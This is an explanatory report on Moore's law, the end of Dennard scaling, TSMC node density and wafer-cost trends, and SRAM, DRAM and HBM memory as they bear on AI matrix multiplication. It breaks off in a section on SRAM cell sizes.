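# Moore's law, memory scaling and photonic matrix multiplication in AI hardware

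## Background: transistors, memory and the arithmetic of neural networks

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, now usually given as two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965, when an economical chip held about fifty components. Over the following decades, people came to use the name for almost every kind of improvement in chips. These improvements matter to AI because neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying matrices, and chips that do this faster and more cheaply have made larger networks affordable. As some of these improvements have slowed, engineers have looked for other ways to multiply matrices. One candidate is the photonic processor, which multiplies matrices with light and leaves the rest of the work to electronics.

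### Transistors, wafers and the cost of a component

A transistor in a digital chip is a miniature switch that turns a current on or off, as ASML's *The building blocks of technology* explains. Manufacturers make transistors by the billion on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that usually measures 300 millimetres across. According to Li's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023), this takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, which can number from a few dozen to thousands. Defects make some dies fail, and larger dies are more likely to contain them. The cost per transistor is therefore the price of the processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it.

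In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number of components per chip. With only a few components, each bears a large share of the price of the silicon and its package. With too many, so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. Ten doublings from about 64 give 65,000, his figure for 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. By this original definition, a chip with more transistors does not count as progress if each transistor costs more.

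The doubling held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", mostly from reducing wasted space between components. Little of that space was left, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. He concluded that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. It slowed at once, and Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, admitted that he had counted on a family of very dense memory chips that never reached the market. Popular accounts tend to merge the 1965 and 1975 predictions. Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor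 Cliff*, for instance, attributes the two-year interval to the 1965 article.

By 1995 Moore could joke that his law had come to mean almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. Four quantities usually hide under the name:

- transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre;
- cost per transistor;
- speed, meaning how many times a second the transistors switch;
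- energy per operation.

The term "Moore's law" could cover all of these improvements because for decades they happened together. "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," Moore wrote, noting that a memory chip with over four million transistors by then cost less than a single transistor had in 1960.

### What a process node is

Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing technology a process node. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has nodes named N5, N3E and N2. Node names originally referred to physical dimensions on the chip. Each new generation used to shrink the printed features by about 30 per cent, which roughly halved the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). According to James in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, this lowered the cost per transistor by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

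Node names stopped matching physical measurements in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shrink the gate, the electrode that controls the switch, faster than the wiring around it. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011, in which nothing measured 22 nanometres. Its gates were 26 nanometres long, half the spacing between its wires was 40 nanometres, and its silicon fins were 8 nanometres wide. The gap has since widened, and node names now indicate little beyond the order of the generations. The industry's 2021 roadmap expected a "2-nanometre" process to place its gates 45 nanometres apart.

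### Dennard scaling and its end

Moore's four quantities moved together because of physics that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Their paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), describes what happens when an engineer divides a transistor's length, width, insulator thickness and supply voltage by the same factor, κ. The current then also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/κ² as much power. It also takes up 1/κ² as much area, so a full chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before, despite holding many more transistors. The circuits run κ times faster because their capacitance (the charge they need for each volt) shrinks while their resistance stays the same. Energy per switching event is power multiplied by time, so it falls by a factor of κ³.

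Scaling makes transistors faster but does not speed up the wires between them. A thinner wire has more resistance, and a signal takes as long to travel along a scaled wire as it did along the original.

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage at every step. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and that miniaturisation does not change. According to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold in a hot chip. At the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power, and a lower threshold would have used more energy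 than it saved. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it stopped falling too. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) places this change slightly earlier, at 130 nanometres. Until then the supply voltage had fallen with the feature size, starting from 5 volts at 500 nanometres.

The table shows the difference over a single generation, with κ = 1.4, which halves the area of a circuit. It applies Dennard's original rules first, then the fixed-voltage rules that he and his colleagues derived in 2006.

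| Quantity after one shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Possible switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Power per circuit | half | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 2 times |
| Energy per operation | 1/2.7 | 1/1.4 |

A chip whose heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation soon becomes impossible to cool, so designers stopped raising clock rates. Constantin notes that clock rates have been flat since 2004, while transistor counts kept rising. Designers used the new transistors to do more work in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for less power, because slower circuits need less energy for each operation. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI now runs, take this idea to an extreme.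 Parallelism helps only with tasks that split into many independent pieces.

### SRAM, DRAM and HBM

All those parallel units need data, which computers hold in several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds hold less. SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor chip and usually takes six transistors to store one bit. It is the fastest of the main kinds because it is next to the arithmetic units. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) sits on separate chips and needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit. The capacitor's charge leaks, so the chip must refresh it periodically. Densities that Samuel Moore collected in 2020 imply that a square millimetre could hold about 48 million bits of SRAM or 200 million bits of DRAM.

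High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of up to 16 DRAM dies placed next to the processor. Each stack of the current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections. This design increases bandwidth, the amount of data that flows each second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack, which holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, with an ordinary DRAM module, which holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes a second. The wait for a single piece of data is about the same in both, between 10 and 100 nanoseconds.

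### Matrix multiplication by hand

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, mixes them in proportions that the network has learned, and passes the results through some simple function. The learned proportions are the weights, and the mixing step is a multiplication by a matrix. Suppose a tiny layer has the weights 2 and 1 in its first row and −1 and 3 in its second, and receives the numbers 4 and 5. Its two outputs are:

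- 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13
- −1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 11

A chip computes the first output by starting from zero, adding 2 × 4 to get 8, and then adding 1 × 5 to get 13. Each of these steps, one multiplication followed by one addition, is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The layer needs four MACs. If a second input arrives, such as 1 and 2, applying the same weights gives 4 and 5 and takes another four MACs. Writing the two inputs side by side as columns makes the calculation a product of two 2 by 2 matrices, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 MACs.

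Multiplying an N by K matrix by a K by M matrix takes N × K × M MACs. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) gives the total as 2MNK operations because it counts multiplications and additions separately. Manufacturers usually do the same, so a chip's advertised operations per second can be double its MACs per second.

A large language model, the network behind a chatbot, multiplies large matrices. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It multiplies each list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies queries by keys to work out how much each token should draw on the others, and uses the result to blend the values. The feed-forward part of the layer uses more large weight matrices. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026) describes all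 of these steps in the form Y = AB. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the queries and keys are new each time, and this difference matters for unusual hardware.

In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, multiplying that list by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, MACs, one per weight. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for every token therefore needs roughly 100 billion MACs per token, plus those for the products of queries and keys. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token and need correspondingly fewer MACs.

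Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Challenging GPU Dominance*, timed a language model with one billion weights on the main processor of an iPhone 15 Pro. Matrix multiplication took 87.6 per cent of the time while the model processed its prompt and 76.2 per cent while it generated its answer. These figures are for one small model on a phone, and the shares will differ in a data centre. Even a special-purpose multiplier that took no time would make the phone only about eight times faster at processing prompts and four times faster at generating answers, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

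### Precision

The resources a MAC uses depend on the precision of its numbers, meaning the number of bits used for each one. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Fewer bits mean smaller multipliers and less data to fetch, but they introduce rounding errors, which a network can often tolerate. Zhang and Huang found that moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights made their models 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Precision also determined which models could run, since a model with eight billion weights fills 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and the phone had eight gigabytes of memory. A quoted speed is hard to interpret without the precision, because the same chip may look several times faster at four bits than at sixteen.

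### Training and inference

Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction, an algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and every weight shifts slightly. This repeats for weeks on very large numbers of examples. Inference uses the finished network, with its weights frozen, while a user waits for an answer. Both consist mainly of matrix multiplication, but because its weights are frozen, inference can run on hardware that would be too slow or energy-intensive to rewrite during training.

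Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, in large matrix-by-matrix products that keep the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. *ProfInfer* (2026) traced a single decoding step and found that every matrix multiplication in it was a matrix times a vector. For each of these products, the chip has to fetch a whole matrix of weights and uses each weight once.

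At eight bits per weight, the illustrative model with 100 billion weights fills 100 gigabytes. Storing it in SRAM at the 2020 density would take about 16,700 square millimetres of silicon, or some twenty chips of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one piece. Ma and Patterson report that Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM, hoping to avoid DRAM, but that both had to add external DRAM once language models outgrew the chips. Eight HBM4 stacks, the number on Nvidia's Rubin GPU, could easily hold the weights and deliver them in about 7.6 milliseconds. A single user could then receive at most about 130 tokens a second, however fast the multipliers were. Keeping up with that rate takes only about 13 trillion MACs a second, within a factor of two of the 17 trillion operations a second that Li quotes for the chip in a 2022 iPhone. Operators partly get around the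 memory limit by batching, which means answering many users at once so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them.

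## Transistor density and the cost of a transistor

Chips are still getting denser, but each new process node now increases density by far less than the doubling associated with Moore's law, and the newest nodes may not make transistors any cheaper. The size of the slowdown depends on whether one measures the density a manufacturer advertises or the lower density of the chips its customers sell.

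### Advertised density and finished chips

Advertised figures usually describe logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a processor. Intel's Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, asked every chipmaker to calculate them in the same way, from two common cells. One is a NAND gate, a tiny circuit of four transistors, and the other is a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit. New Electronics' *Intel fellow calls for standardised density metric* sets out the formula:

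density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. If a node fitted 160 million transistors into a square millimetre of NAND gates and 180 million into a square millimetre of flip-flops, its weighted density would be 168 million transistors per square millimetre. Bohr wanted manufacturers to publish the size of an SRAM cell separately, because chips differ widely in how much of their area goes to memory.

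A finished chip has a lower transistor density than the foundry advertises. Apple's A14 Bionic is a phone processor made on N5 (it is unrelated to TSMC's later A14 node). TechPowerUp (2020) reported that ICmasters, a firm that takes chips apart, found 11.8 billion transistors on its 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. TSMC had advertised 171.3 million for N5. According to SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*, Apple's earlier processors had reached at least 90 per cent of the theoretical density, while this one reached 78 per cent. TSMC had claimed a 1.8-fold gain in density over the previous node, N7, but Apple's gain was 1.49-fold.

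Much of the shortfall arises because SRAM shrinks more slowly than logic, as do analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. TSMC therefore also publishes a "chip density" for an imaginary chip that is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) notes.

From N5 to N3E, overall chip density rose less than logic density. TSMC advertised 1.6 times the logic density, but the SRAM cell stayed the same size. If analog circuits became 1.1 times denser, a chip with 50% of its area in logic, 30% in SRAM and 20% in analog would shrink to 0.5/1.6 + 0.3/1 + 0.2/1.1 = 0.79 of its former area. It would be 1.26 times as dense, close to TSMC's figure of 1.3.

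### From N5 to A14

TSMC states each node's density gain relative to an earlier node. For N2P, a faster version of N2 with the same design rules, TSMC gives 1.2 times the logic density of N3E and 1.15 times its chip density. A16 offers 1.07 to 1.10 times the chip density of N2P. For A14, TSMC (2025) promised over 20 per cent more logic density than N2, and Tom's Hardware lists 1.23 times for logic and 1.2 times for a mixed chip. Multiplying these gains gives each node's density relative to N5.

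| Node | Volume production | Logic density | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| N3E | late 2023 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| N2 | late 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| A16 | 2027 | not stated | 1.6 |
| A14 | 2028 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

TSMC began volume production of N2 on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. A16 has slipped from 2026 to 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told reporters that the process would be ready in 2026 but customers' products would reach volume in 2027.

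If density grows by a factor r in t years, it doubles every t × ln 2 ÷ ln r years. TSMC's claimed 1.8-fold gain between N7 in 2018 and N5 in 2020 gives a doubling time of 2.4 years, close to Moore's two. Between N5 and N2, about five and a half years apart, the doubling time was 5.8 years for logic and 9.5 years for a mixed chip. A14 should follow N2 by two and a half to three years, and TSMC's figures imply a doubling time over that period of eight to ten years for logic and roughly ten for a mixed chip.

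Absolute densities are harder to compare than these ratios. Reference tables commonly list N3E at 216 million transistors per square millimetre and N2 at 313 million. That would be a 45 per cent gain, more than twice what TSMC states, so the two densities almost certainly come from different counting methods.

Transistor counts from finished chips are consistent with the slower pace. Apple's best phone processor went from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 20 billion in the A18 Pro of 2024, which implies a doubling about every five years. The first N2 products arrived in 2026, but Apple has published too little to extend the series. Apple (2026) advertised greater transistor density in a smaller die when it announced the M6, its first 2-nanometre chip, but gave no transistor count. *Apple A20 Pro* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the A20 Pro, which went on sale in phones in September 2026,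 has more processing units than the A19 Pro on a chip of the same size. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) still left the transistor count blank at the end of November.

Published figures for AMD's server processor Venice give only an upper limit on the transistor density of its N2 dies. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* puts the processor at 203 billion transistors, spread over N2 dies that do the computing and 6-nanometre dies that handle input and output. There are eight N2 dies of about 165 square millimetres each, by the measurements in Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026). If they held every transistor in the package, their density would be 154 million per square millimetre. The true figure is lower because the two input and output dies also hold transistors. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice “Zen 6C” CPU Die Size Analyzed*, estimates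 that these cover at least 375 square millimetres each. If they held 40 million transistors per square millimetre, an assumed figure, the density of the N2 dies would be about 131 million, no higher than that of Apple's N5 phone chip of 2020. The comparison favours the phone chip, because server processors use larger, faster cells, but it still shows that an advertised density is a poor guide to the density of a product.

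Comparing two generations of one design removes some of that distortion. According to a leaker cited by Wccftech, AMD's desktop N2 die has 12 cores and 48 megabytes of cache, while its predecessor has 8 cores and 32 megabytes. The new die is 5 to 7 per cent larger. If each core contains as many transistors as before, density rose by a factor of about 1.4. The older die uses a refined version of N5, so this is close to the 1.5 in the table.

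Manufacturers can also put more transistors in a package by adding silicon. The MI455X, an AI processor that AMD (2026) presented in July, has 320 billion transistors on 2- and 3-nanometre dies. TSMC (2026) now makes packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028. Silicon per package would grow about 2.5-fold in two years, faster than Moore's law. But a transistor in a bigger package takes up as much silicon as before, so this growth does not make transistors cheaper.

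### Where the remaining gains come from

Placing features closer together was once the main source of density, but it has fallen behind schedule. The industry's 2021 roadmap expected gates 45 nanometres apart and the finest wires 20 nanometres apart by 2025, but the published figures for N2 are 48 and 26. N3E already had gates 48 nanometres apart, the spacing the roadmap expected in 2022. The roadmap's next target is wires 16 nanometres apart in 2027, but TSMC's new node that year will be A16, which reuses N2P's transistors.

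N2 is denser than N3E even though its gates are no closer together, in large part because it uses a new type of transistor. Leading chips have used FinFETs since the early 2010s. In a FinFET, the current flows through an upright fin of silicon and the gate wraps around three sides of it. N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* (2026) explains that the gate's tighter control reduces the current that leaks when the transistor is off. Leakage also stopped supply voltages from falling in the 2000s.

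Gate-all-around transistors also save area because their nanosheets are stacked vertically, whereas a FinFET needs more fins side by side to carry more current. Designers can also make a sheet slightly wider or narrower instead of having to add or remove whole fins. TSMC's NanoFlex scheme lets designers mix short, dense cells with taller, faster ones on the same chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) attributes most of N2's improvement to the new transistors and NanoFlex together.

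Nanosheets are harder to make than fins. The manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium to leave the silicon sheets suspended, and deposits insulator and metal in the gaps around them. Small variations in any of these steps can spoil transistors and lower the yield.

Changes to the layout of a logic cell save more space. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* separates changes that reduce a cell's height from those that reduce its width. A cell becomes shorter if fewer wires run across it, or if the electrical contact to the gate sits directly above the transistor instead of beside it. It becomes narrower if there is less empty space between it and its neighbour. SemiWiki reported that Intel improved density by about 20 per cent at its 10-nanometre node just by cutting the number of inactive "dummy" gates between neighbouring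 cells from two to one. Engineers can remove that second gate only once, and Moore made the same point in 1975 about the "cleverness" that had supplied much of the early growth.

The smallest gains come from refining an existing node. A13, which TSMC plans for 2029, shrinks every dimension of A14 by about 3 per cent, which reduces area by about 6 per cent (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). N2U, due in 2028, adds 2 to 3 per cent to the logic density of N2P. Customers can reuse their existing designs on either, which saves them most of the expense of moving to a new node.

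A16 gets its extra density from backside power delivery. In most chips, the wires that supply power share the space above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. A16 moves the power wires underneath. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* (2025), TSMC builds the transistors as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a blank one, and grinds away the original silicon until only a few micrometres remain. It then deposits thick copper lines on the back and connects them directly to the transistors. TSMC aims for A16 to run 8 to 10 per cent faster than N2P or use 15 to 20 per cent less power. The extra steps are expensive, and the process mainly benefits large AI processors that draw a lot of power.

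The complementary transistor, or CFET, is a later possibility. Digital circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which sit side by side today, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Electronics For You describes it as a longer-term research project that would follow further versions of the nanosheet.

Placing features much closer together would require finer lithography. The most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so they can print features about 40 per cent smaller. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, priced the first High-NA model at about $400 million.

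Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A process in 2027 or 2028. TSMC does not plan to use them for any node through 2029. Zhang said TSMC's engineers were still getting gains from ordinary EUV. He called High-NA "very, very expensive" but accepted that TSMC might need it one day. The alternative to High-NA is to print a dense layer in several exposures, each of which adds steps and cost.

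### Deriving the cost per transistor

The number of working transistors on a wafer depends on density and yield, so

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × density × yield),

where the yield is the share of the silicon that ends up in working chips. Wafers have kept the same size, so from one node to the next only three ratios matter. If the yield does not change, the cost per transistor changes by the rise in wafer price divided by the gain in density.

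On a mixed chip, N2 has 1.15 times the transistor density of N3E, but reports differ on how much more its wafers cost. PhoneArena describes an August 2025 report that N2 wafers would cost $30,000, 50 per cent more than the $20,000 it gave for 3-nanometre wafers. Each transistor would then cost 1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30 times as much. A later report from Taiwan put the price rise at 10 to 20 per cent. A transistor would then cost 0.96 to 1.04 times as much, which is roughly flat. On a pure-logic chip, a transistor would cost 25 per cent more with the 50 per cent price rise, and between 8 per cent less and the same with the smaller rise.

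Both reports are compatible with a price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer, but they disagree about the current price of a 3-nanometre (N3) wafer. The later report reached its lower percentage by putting the N3 price at $25,000 to $27,000, and $30,000 is 11 to 20 per cent above that. If N3 wafers already cost $25,000 or more, the increase that the first report expected at N2 has already happened at N3.

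In 2025, Tom's Hardware published rumoured prices of $10,000 for N7, $16,000 for N5, $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, $30,000 for N2 and $45,000 for A16. The table shows each price rise divided by TSMC's gain in chip density, assuming constant yield.

| Step | Wafer price | Chip density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E, if N3 costs $18,000–20,000 | × 1.13–1.25 | × 1.3 | × 0.87–0.96 |
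| N5 to N3E, if N3 costs $25,000–27,000 | × 1.56–1.69 | × 1.3 | × 1.20–1.30 |
| N3E to N2, price up 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.15 | × 1.30 |
| N3E to N2, price up 10–20% | × 1.1–1.2 | × 1.15 | × 0.96–1.04 |
| N2P to A16 | × 1.5 | × 1.07–1.10 | × 1.36–1.40 |

From N5 to N2, the price rises by a factor of 1.88 and chip density by a factor of 1.5. A transistor on a mixed chip therefore costs about 25 per cent more, whichever N3 price is right. For logic alone, density rises by a factor of 1.9, so the cost per transistor hardly changes. The A16 row is the least certain, because the newspaper that reported the $45,000 figure mentioned only "more advanced nodes", and Tom's Hardware inferred that it meant A16.

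Yield can change these results. If the share of working silicon were 10 per cent lower on N2 than on N3E, the 30 per cent increase would become 45 per cent, and the flat case would become a rise of 6 to 16 per cent. Yields usually improve as a process matures, so comparing a new node with an old one makes the new one look worse than it will be two years later.

### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

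Some people in the industry think that the decline in cost ended long before N2. At IEDM 2023, a conference on electronic devices, Milind Shah of Google said that transistor cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Up to 28 nm, each generation had cut the cost of a transistor to about 0.7 of its previous level. At that rate, the six generations from 28 nm to 3 nm (20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3) would have cut the cost to about an eighth (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

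According to Sims in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, Shah's chart showed the price of 100 million logic gates. Zvi Or-Bach, who had made the same claim in 2014, first reported the talk. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion because he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them.

The rumoured wafer prices support Shah only in part. A flat line is a fair description of transistor cost in whole chips but too pessimistic for logic alone. Wafer prices rose 5.3-fold, from $3,000 at 28 nanometres to $16,000 at N5. TSMC advertised three times the logic density for N7 as for its 16-nanometre node, and a further 1.8 times for N5. Together these make a 5.4-fold gain, and the gain from 28 nanometres was larger still because the 16-nanometre node was already denser. On advertised logic density, transistors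 therefore kept getting cheaper at least until N5, though more slowly than before. Density rose less in finished chips. From N7 to N5 the wafer price rose 1.6 times, which made a transistor 11 per cent cheaper at the advertised density gain of 1.8 times but 7 per cent more expensive at the 1.49 times that Apple achieved.

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, starts from a rule of thumb that Moore used in the 1990s, which held that his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30 per cent from one generation to the next. When density doubles, a 30 per cent rise still makes a transistor 35 per cent cheaper (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). When density rises by only 7 per cent, any larger increase in the cost of silicon makes a transistor more expensive. Hutcheson notes in *Moore's Law broken?* that general inflation of 4 per cent a year adds up to 8.2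 per cent over two years, which would be enough even without any extra complexity in the process. This argument works for prices in current dollars. If the price of a wafer rises only with inflation, its transistors are still about 7 per cent cheaper in real terms. The case for a real increase therefore rests on complexity, which is the reason Hutcheson (2025) gives in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* for concluding that the cost of wafer area is now rising faster than density.

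The most detailed estimate is in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), where the analyst Ben Bajarin models the cost of making a billion transistors on a very large AI chip. He estimates about $5.4 on N5 and about $11 on A16, though the A16 figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. He thinks the cost was already nearly flat at earlier nodes, and that the old framework held through N3E but stopped holding at N2 and A16. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

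A rough calculation shows how a figure like $5.4 could arise. Suppose an AI chip measures 800 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. About 64 such chips fit on a wafer, so at $16,000 per wafer each costs $250, or $3.1 per billion transistors if every chip works. If only 58 per cent work, the cost rises to $5.4 per billion. Such losses are mainly due to the chip's size. With 0.07 defects per square centimetre scattered at random, 57 per cent of these chips would have no defects, compared with 94 per cent of phone chips the size of the A14 Bionic. Manufacturers recover some of the losses by selling defective chips with the faulty units switched off.

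Bajarin's doubling is also somewhat larger than the rumoured prices imply. The wafer price rises 2.8-fold from N5 to A16 and chip density about 1.6-fold, so a transistor should cost about 1.7 times as much at equal yield. Lower yields on large chips, or a smaller density gain than TSMC advertises, could account for the rest. But his model uses wafer prices as an input, so it does not independently confirm them.

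These calculations rely on estimated wafer prices, because TSMC does not comment on its prices, which vary with the customer and the volume. Apple reportedly pays less than its competitors do. Prices also include TSMC's margin. The company aims for an overall gross margin of 53 per cent, and if N2 earns that, a $30,000 wafer costs about $14,000 to produce. Some of the recent price increase may therefore reflect high demand and the dominance of TSMC, which had 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in mid-2025. Buyers pay more per transistor either way, but competition could reverse only the part of the increase that comes from higher margins.

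Investment figures avoid this problem because they exclude TSMC's margin. Bajarin estimates that equipping a factory to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. That is 1.75 to 1.88 times as much for a 1.5-fold gain in chip density at N2, so investment per transistor has risen by 17 to 25 per cent. Part of the reason is that gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery make much older equipment obsolete, whereas chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70 per cent of their equipment at the previous major transition. These are one analyst's estimates, and investment is only part of a wafer's cost, but they suggest that higher margins do not explain the whole increase.

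Uncertainty about yields is harder to resolve. TSMC's *Logic* reports yields above roughly 90 per cent for a 256-megabit SRAM test circuit on N2 in 2024, before volume production began. At the density TSMC gives for that memory, the circuit covers about seven square millimetres, less than a hundredth of the area of a large AI chip, so the result is weak evidence of how many AI chips will work.

The formula also leaves out the cost of designing a chip. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate of $725 million for a 2-nanometre design, but warns that the figure probably covers a whole family of products. The $725 million comes to about $7 per chip if spread over 100 million phones, and $725 per chip if spread over a million AI processors.

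## Memory: SRAM, DRAM and stacked memory

SRAM and DRAM are both shrinking more slowly, for unrelated reasons, and SRAM's slowdown limits the density of mixed chips. The six transistors in an SRAM cell must be balanced against one another, which gets harder as they shrink. A DRAM cell must hold a certain electric charge however small its footprint becomes. Manufacturers now stack DRAM chips to feed AI processors faster, but stacking does not lower the cost per bit, and a shortage that began in 2025 has since multiplied the price of DRAM.

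### Why an SRAM cell shrinks less than logic

Four of the cell's six transistors form a loop that holds the bit, with each half of the loop keeping the other in its state. The other two connect the loop to a pair of wires, called bitlines, through which the processor reads and writes. To write a new value, the bitlines have to overpower the loop. In Semiconductor Engineering's *SRAM Scaling Issues, And What Comes Next*, Cheng Wang of the chip designer Flex Logix explains that the loop must be strong enough to keep its value in normal operation but weak enough for a write to overturn it. A logic gate doesn't have these conflicting requirements, because nothing resists its new output.

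The cell therefore depends on the relative strengths of its transistors, and FinFETs limit the choice of strengths because each transistor must have a whole number of fins. Chipmakers made logic cells shorter partly by removing fins, but the densest SRAM cells already use only one fin for each of their six transistors. Designers also packed SRAM cells more tightly than logic from the start, so SRAM gains little from the layout changes that still shrink logic cells.

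Several other problems get worse as SRAM cells shrink. Transistors that should be identical differ more at smaller sizes, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells needs almost all of them to work. When all six transistors in a cell are the same size, a write can fail at low voltage, so designers add "assist" circuits that briefly push a bitline below zero volts or lower the cell's supply voltage. These circuits take up space around the cells. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows access, and an alpha particle flips the bit in a small cell more easily than in a large one.

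Geert Hellings of the research institute imec calculated that replacing fins 5 nanometres wide with nanosheets about 15 nanometres wide would make an SRAM cell 40 nanometres taller, because its height spans four fins. Designers had to recover that space elsewhere before they could shrink the cell. Adjustable sheet widths partly make up for this. Intel's engineers used them to balance reading against writing without one of the usual assist techniques, according to their paper, quoted in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025).

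### Cell sizes from N5 to N2

TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres on its N5 process. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell was 5 per cent smaller, at 0.0199, on N3, the first 3-nanometre process, but 0.021 again on N3E, the version most customers use. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave 0.0175 for N2 shortly before TSMC presented the process. That would make N2's cells 1.2 times as dense as N5's after about five and a half years. At that rate, density would double in 21 years.

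TSMC's own papers do not support the 0.0175 figure. TSMC's *Memory* summarises an N2 array from 2025 that stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre with a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as N5's. The smaller figure was probably calculated from array densities. Press reports put N3E at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre and N2 at 38, and shrinking N3E's cell in the same proportion gives 0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38 = 0.0176. But the 31.8 was WikiChip Fuse's rough estimate. TSMC describes the N2 array as 1.1 times as dense as its predecessor, which implies about 34.6 for the older one.

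| Process | Cell area (µm²) | Array density (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 | about 32 (estimate) |
| N3 | 0.0199 | 33.6 (estimate) |
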